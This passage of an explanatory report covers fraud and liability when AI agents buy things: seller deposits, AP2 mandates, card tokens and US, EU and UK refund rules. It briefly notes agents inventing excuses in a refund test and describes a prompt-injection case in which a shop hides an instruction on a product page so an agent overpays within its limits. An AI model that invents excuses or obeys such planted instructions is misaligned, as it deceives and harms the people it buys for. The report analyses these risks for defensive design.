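The seller needs only one $60 deposit to cover all its sales, because it loses the deposit the first time a check catches it cheating. If one sale in 1,000 is checked, it would make 1,000 dishonest sales on average before then and save $60. Checking one sale in 100 would lower the deposit to $6 but add a cent to the cost of each sale.

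The seller mustn't be able to tell which sales the market will check, or it will cheat only on the others. Check results must also arrive quickly. A seller that can make 10,000 sales before the first result would save $600 by cheating and lose only its $60 deposit, so the market should limit how many sales a seller can make while checks are pending. Even a $60 deposit would exclude the many x402 sellers that earn only a few dollars.

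Checking work by repeating it is simplest when there is only one correct answer, such as the total of a set of accounts. The checker runs the same calculation and compares the results. Two good translations of a contract will differ, however, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The checker also needs the original data, because a coffee price looked up an hour later may have changed. Repeating the work roughly doubles its cost, so it makes most sense when only a sample of jobs is checked.

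A cryptographic proof lets the buyer confirm that a specified program, run on specified data, produced the result, without trusting an evaluator or repeating the work. The seller's computer generates the proof, which is short and quick to check. But generating it usually takes far more computing than the work itself, which makes it impractical for many tasks that use large AI models. The proof also can't show that the program was a good choice or that the data was true, so a correct calculation based on last week's coffee prices would pass.

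A digital signature may be enough to verify the coffee price. If the exchange where the coffee trades signs each price along with the time, a reseller can pass on the signed message, and the importer's agent can check with very little computation that the price is genuine and recent. The importer still has to trust the exchange, but not the reseller.

None of these methods can confirm that a bicycle has arrived in good condition. A courier's record can show that a box reached the right address, but someone has to open it to find out what the seller sent.

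## Authorising payments and deciding who bears the loss

A buyer who receives an empty box may be unable to prove what the seller sent, but may still get the money back, depending mostly on how they paid. Banks and card networks can return a payment and cut off a seller that cheats.

### How banks stopped a spam business

Storm kept making sales despite spam filters, but payment firms later seriously damaged similar businesses. A card payment passes through two banks. The issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, sends the money over a network such as Visa to the acquiring bank, where the seller has its account. If customers dispute their payments and the seller has disappeared, the acquiring bank must cover the refunds, so it has a reason to find out who its sellers are.

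In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam over three months in 2010, and bought some of the drugs, software and imitation luxury goods advertised. They identified the bank that received the money for 76 purchases. Only 13 banks received these payments, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

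Spammers could easily replace most of what they needed other than a bank account. A new web address cost less than a dollar, and 1,000 infected computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. But opening an account with an acquiring bank took days or weeks, and even an account through a middleman took at least five days.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners exploited this weakness. A brand owner could make a test purchase from a seller of counterfeits and complain to the card network, which identified the acquiring bank and threatened it with fines. They completed 429 orders from 40 sales networks and compared them with the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

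When accounts that had drawn complaints fell out of use, the next order went to an account at a different bank in 33 of 48 cases and to another account at the same bank in five. No later order succeeded in the other ten cases (21%), only slightly more than the 18% for accounts without complaints, so the main effect of complaints was to make sellers change banks.

Changing banks is expensive for a seller. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10% of each seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller that loses its account will probably forfeit this money. A seller with sales of $1 million a month would lose about $600,000 if its bank held the money for 180 days. This money works like a deposit and raises the expected penalty, *F*.

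Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. One software maker complained about every network that sold it and every new account those networks opened, until a forum member reported that all the networks had closed. Drug sellers faced less thorough pressure and found ways around it. Some asked new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, but one advertiser said only about 10% of orders then went through. Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 nearly 90% of drug payments had the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study only about 30% did.

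A few software sellers switched to PayPal or Bitcoin, reportedly without success. McCoy and colleagues point out that such alternatives depend on customers knowing how to use them and being willing to bother. Buying agents could remove that obstacle, because an agent with a stablecoin wallet can pay a stranger as easily as by card.

### Payments with no acquiring bank

When money moves between wallets that buyers and sellers control themselves, no acquiring bank has to cover refunds. An x402 facilitator doesn't owe the seller's customers anything either. Nobody holds back part of the seller's revenue, and a banned seller can open another wallet in seconds.

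The companies that issue stablecoins have some of a bank's power. Circle, for example, can freeze USDC at a particular address. But freezing the money doesn't return it to the buyer, and a thief can exchange it for another token before anyone complains. Exchanges that turn stablecoins into dollars are probably the closest equivalent to the banks behind the spam business, since they usually check their customers' identities. However, a seller that spends its stablecoins on computing time or other agents' services may never need an exchange.

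Enforcement through payment firms can also hurt honest sellers. McCoy and colleagues report that sellers classed as risky might pay 10% or more of their revenue in processing fees, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. An honest seller in the wrong category pays the higher fee, and one that a bank drops by mistake may lose weeks of sales.

### A purchase under AP2

Payment firms need to know what a customer agreed to before they can make sensible decisions about refunds. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to record this agreement. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, where work on the standard continues, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

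AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each mandate is open while it contains only the customer's limits, and closed once it refers to a specific order.

Suppose a father wants his agent to buy a child's bicycle for up to $200 from any of three shops while he is on a long flight. The purchase runs as follows.

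1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with these limits.
2. The father reads and approves them on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. The signed mandates include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as is practical.
3. The agent chooses a bicycle, and the shop signs the cart, which lists the item and price.
4. The agent closes both mandates by signing them with its own key. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the cart, so nobody can change the price afterwards without invalidating the mandates.
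5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, checks the payment mandate against the father's limits and releases a means of payment.
6. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor takes the money.
7. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If the father is available, he can approve the finished cart himself instead of setting limits in advance. Either way, ordinary software has to do the checking, even if the shop or the wallet company also uses an AI model.

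AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the seller or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. But a hijacked agent might ignore this rule and try to spend $200 at each of the three shops, so the credential provider should also refuse a second payment under the same mandate.

The strength of the evidence depends on who holds the customer's signing key. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that a trusted agent provider may sign instead of the customer. The shop has good evidence that the father approved the limits if he signs with a key on his own phone, but if the agent's developer signs for him, the shop has to rely on the developer's claim that he approved them.

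### Card tokens and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Visa and Mastercard offer a simpler protection, a token that stands in for the card number. The network can tie the token to a particular agent and limit where, when and how much that agent can spend. A shop that leaks the token therefore exposes much less than one that leaks a card number. But the token doesn't normally record what the customer asked for, so it provides less evidence than an AP2 mandate about whether the agent bought the right thing.

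OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Its first use was Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers in the United States, as FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* describes. The customer confirms an order in the chat. A payment company then issues a token that works for one checkout at one seller, up to a maximum amount, and expires at a set time. The seller charges the token through its own payment processor and handles delivery and returns as usual.

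As published in 2025, this protocol had no equivalent of AP2's signed mandate, so the proof that the customer confirmed the order was mainly in OpenAI's records. A shop and a bank that both trust OpenAI may accept those records as proof. AP2's signatures are more useful when the companies have no existing relationship. The methods can also work together, since an AP2 credential provider can request an agent token from a card network.

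### Theft, deception and non-delivery

The table follows three failures through each method, assuming that the customer ultimately pays by card.

| Failure | AP2 | Card network's agent token | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's credential | The thief can make only purchases within the open mandate | The thief can spend only within the token's limits | The thief can use the token only at one seller, up to the approved amount |
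| A seller misleads the agent into a bad purchase within its limits | Every check succeeds | The network approves the payment | The customer can still refuse, if they notice |
| The seller doesn't deliver | The signed cart shows what the seller promised | The customer can dispute the payment | The customer can dispute the payment |

All three methods work well against theft, because they reduce the gain, *G*. A thief with an ordinary card number might spend thousands of dollars, whereas one with the father's mandate and his agent's key could at most buy a bicycle for $200. This protection disappears if the thief takes over the father's whole account and can approve new mandates.

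The limits on an agent's payments also have to be set. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's sample code for purchases without the customer present includes a list of allowed payees and a price range. The sample for purchases with the customer present leaves both empty, so a developer who copies it without filling them in loses that protection.

None of the methods detects deception. Suppose one of the three shops hides an instruction in a product page, and the agent pays $195 for a bicycle worth $80. The father authorised a bicycle from that shop at that price, so every signature is valid. AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", and AP2 relies on the limits to contain the damage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier test of attacks on AP2, similarly notes that the protocol secures what an agent executes but not how it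 decides.

A limit caps each customer's loss, but the fraudster's total gain can still be large. If the same trick works on 10,000 agents, the shop takes an extra $1.15 million without exceeding anyone's mandate. A father who named the exact model of bicycle would be much safer, but would have done most of the agent's work himself. Restricting the agent to shops he already knows is probably a better compromise.

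A mandate can't make a merchant deliver. The merchant's signature on the cart makes it hard for the merchant to deny what it promised, but a fraudulent merchant can sign a cart and send nothing, even though PayPal describes the signature as a guarantee that the merchant will fulfil the order.

The original version of AP2 lists evidence for such disputes. If a shop doesn't deliver, an adjudicator would find a mandate and a payment confirmation but no proof of shipping. This works for a bicycle but would be less useful to the coffee importer, because a seller of stale prices can prove that it sent something. The list also covers an agent that exceeds its mandate or chooses the wrong item, but not one that a seller tricks into a bad purchase within its limits. The list is only a guide, and each payment network sets its own rules on who pays.

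### Who pays after each failure

Evidence is useful only if someone has to act on it. The table shows who would normally bear a consumer's loss under the main American and European rules. The law on agents is unsettled, so the middle column is partly a prediction.

| Payment method | Thief uses the login or card | Seller misleads the agent within its limits | Seller never delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
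| US credit card | Bank or seller, after at most $50 | Customer, unless the goods don't match their description | Seller, or its bank if the seller has vanished |
| US bank transfer | Bank, after $50 to $500 if the customer reports it in time | Probably the customer | Customer |
| EU bank transfer | Bank, after at most €50 | Probably the customer | Usually the customer |
| UK bank transfer | Bank, after at most £35 | Unclear | The two banks, up to £85,000, if the seller was a fraud |
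| Stablecoin from the customer's own wallet | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Cards give customers the most protection against ordinary sellers. The issuing bank can reverse a payment for goods that never arrived or don't match their description, and it recovers the money from the acquiring bank, which takes it from the seller. If a thief used the card online, the seller usually bears the loss, but it can often pass it to the issuing bank by having the customer confirm the payment with that bank. A customer can't get a chargeback for a bad deal that the seller described honestly.

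### Regulation E and the customer who shared a login

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank must bear most of the loss from such a transfer. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

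The exclusion applies even if that person exceeds their instructions. If a woman gives her nephew her debit card to spend $200 and he spends $900, she bears the full cost. An agent with her bank login could put her in the same position. But if a stranger steals the login from the agent, she has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised, because she never gave the stranger access.

Prompt injection falls between these cases. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent made the transfer. The customer can argue that the fraudster started the transfer by taking control of the agent. Regulation E also refers to a "person" with access, and software is not a person. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, and a court applying the same reasoning here might conclude that the customer made the transfer herself. But that ruling concerned hacking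 laws, so it doesn't decide this question.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, acknowledges that it is unclear how the 1978 law applies to payments made by agents. Its white paper also identifies possible gaps in the Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, but the association does not call for immediate new regulation. Banks have an interest in how the law is interpreted, since they would pay for many of the refunds under a broad definition of an unauthorised transfer.

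Regulation E protects only consumers. The coffee importer's business account doesn't qualify, so the importer would depend on its contract with the bank and on other commercial law.

### Refunds in Europe

In the European Union, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The outcome therefore depends on whether the customer consented to the payment in the way agreed with the bank. A signed mandate could make that consent easier to show, even if the agent then chose badly. In November 2025 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on rules that would also refund customers tricked by someone impersonating their bank, but these would not cover a payment an agent makes to a fake bicycle shop.

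Britain goes further and has, since October 2024, required banks to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the fraudster's bank a reason to check its customers, much as chargebacks do for an acquiring bank. The rules cover a shop that never intended to deliver, but not an honest shop that sells a disappointing bicycle. They were also written for people who believed a lie, so when only an agent has read the lie, a bank might argue that the seller never deceived the customer.

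British credit-card customers have a separate right to hold the card company jointly liable with the seller if the seller breaks a contract for goods priced above £100 and up to £30,000. This can protect the buyer of a bicycle even if the shop goes bankrupt. But the right depends on a direct enough link between the card company and the seller, and a company that takes the payment on the agent's behalf could break that link.

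UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, has asked regulators, government and industry to clarify how existing liability rules apply when agents act for consumers, and to consider the responsibility of technology companies whose models and agents criminals use for fraud. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, also treats liability as unresolved. It looks to the Mills Review, a study of AI for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, to address the main barrier the retailers face.

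None of these refund systems covers a stablecoin payment between self-held wallets. The buyer can ask the seller to return the money, or sue if it can find the seller. AP2 includes sample code for purchases through x402, so a buyer could have excellent evidence that the seller broke a promise but no bank to send it to. For larger stablecoin purchases, the buyer needs protection in place before paying, such as escrow.

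### "My agent did it"

A customer who regrets a purchase can also abuse refund rights by falsely blaming the agent, keeping the goods and asking the bank for the money back. AP2 calls this first-party misuse and offers the signed mandate as evidence against such claims.

False claims are expensive for shops. Suppose the $200 bicycle cost the shop $180, and each lost dispute carries a $20 fee. An honest sale earns the shop $20, but a successful false claim costs it $200, the profit on ten honest sales. The shop would lose money overall if more than one customer in eleven lied and won the dispute.

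A mandate is strongest when the customer approved the finished cart, because a customer who signed for a red bicycle can hardly claim that the agent chose it without permission. A customer who signed only a set of limits can claim, perhaps truthfully, that a hidden instruction on a web page misled the agent. The shop can show that it received a valid order, but the order looks the same whether or not the agent was misled.

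Agents could also increase the number of disputes. A person whose time is worth $20 an hour would not spend half an hour trying to recover $5, but an agent could file the claim for a few cents. Many of these claims would be justified, and sellers that cheat people out of small sums would have more to fear. But agents can invent excuses, as some did in Vals AI's test with the missed train refund.

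NewtonX's *A $385B liability vacuum* reports that Visa handled over 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, or about 5% growth a year. The increase doesn't show that disputes have become more common relative to purchases, because people also made more card payments. The total also doesn't separate false claims from honest ones.

### How the loss affects each party's care

When a fraudster has disappeared, someone else has to bear the loss, and who bears it affects how hard each party tries to prevent the next fraud. Suppose dishonest listings trick a shopping agent on 2% of purchases, and each fraud costs $100. The agent's developer could add a check that costs 50 cents per purchase and stops three quarters of the frauds. The customer could spend a minute reviewing each purchase, which takes time worth 33 cents and stops half of the frauds.

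| Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected fraud loss | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Customer | $0.33 | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Developer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Both | $0.83 | $0.25 | $1.08 |

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to check and the customer to leave the agent alone. But the developer will pay for the check only if it saves enough of the developer's own money. If the developer bears a share *s* of the loss *L*, and the check costs *k* and lowers the chance of fraud by *d*, the check is worthwhile for the developer when

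*s* × *d* × *L* > *k*

With these numbers, *s* must exceed one third. A developer that bears none of the loss might still add the check to attract customers, but customers would have to know which agents are safer. The people with the weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice their losses, so competition may not be enough.

Putting the whole loss on the developer creates other problems. Customers would have no reason to set sensible limits, and some would make false claims. The developer might also protect itself by letting the agent buy only from large, established shops, which would shut out honest newcomers. Having the customer bear a small share of the loss makes carelessness less tempting. British banks, for instance, may deduct up to £100 from most refunds for fraudulent transfers.

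AP2's original designers wanted the customer, the seller or the bank to be responsible in most cases, with an exception for decisive errors by the agent. In the example above, that exception would have to cover an agent that is deceived by a dishonest listing. Otherwise, the party best able to prevent the fraud would have little reason to do so.

### The banks' warning of September 2026

According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping by agents on 22 September 2026. In their report, the banks warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They said customers "are not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to contact if something goes wrong.

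The banks gave two examples of how an agent can weaken existing protection. It may ask for the customer's card details and type them into a website, which exposes the full card number and gives up the protection of a limited token. It may also steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker refund rights. A developer that earns a fee from a particular payment method would have a reason to build an agent that does this.

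The banks want sellers and payment firms to know when an agent is involved in a purchase, and more openness about how agents decide. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that they want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment. This would help with the hardest disputes because it could show whether the agent ignored its instructions or a seller misled it. But the agent's developer would probably hold much of the record and could have an interest in the outcome. The record would also reveal a lot about the customer.

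Reuters reports that the six banks are keen to enable shopping by agents. ING's *AI can now shop for you if you let it* describes an assistant that bought concert tickets, carrying out every step after the customer had chosen the tickets and approved the purchase. The banks also have commercial reasons to favour cards and bank accounts over payment methods that bypass them, but they are right that stablecoins offer weaker protection.

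Five days before the banks' report, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks of agents and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that the banks were calling for standards while payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology.

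Most customers may not be ready to give agents this much freedom. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports that only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, and that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agents buy more. Mastercard sells products that address the fear of fraud, but customers' caution is reasonable while nobody can tell them who would pay for an agent's mistake.

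PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest American banks turn away agents that use a customer's login. Outside agents may view accounts but can't move money on their own. This stops a hijacked agent from emptying an account directly, and it avoids the question of who would be liable under Regulation E. But customers who want an agent to pay for them will need another method. Using a card preserves most of their refund rights, which they give up if they fund a stablecoin wallet instead.
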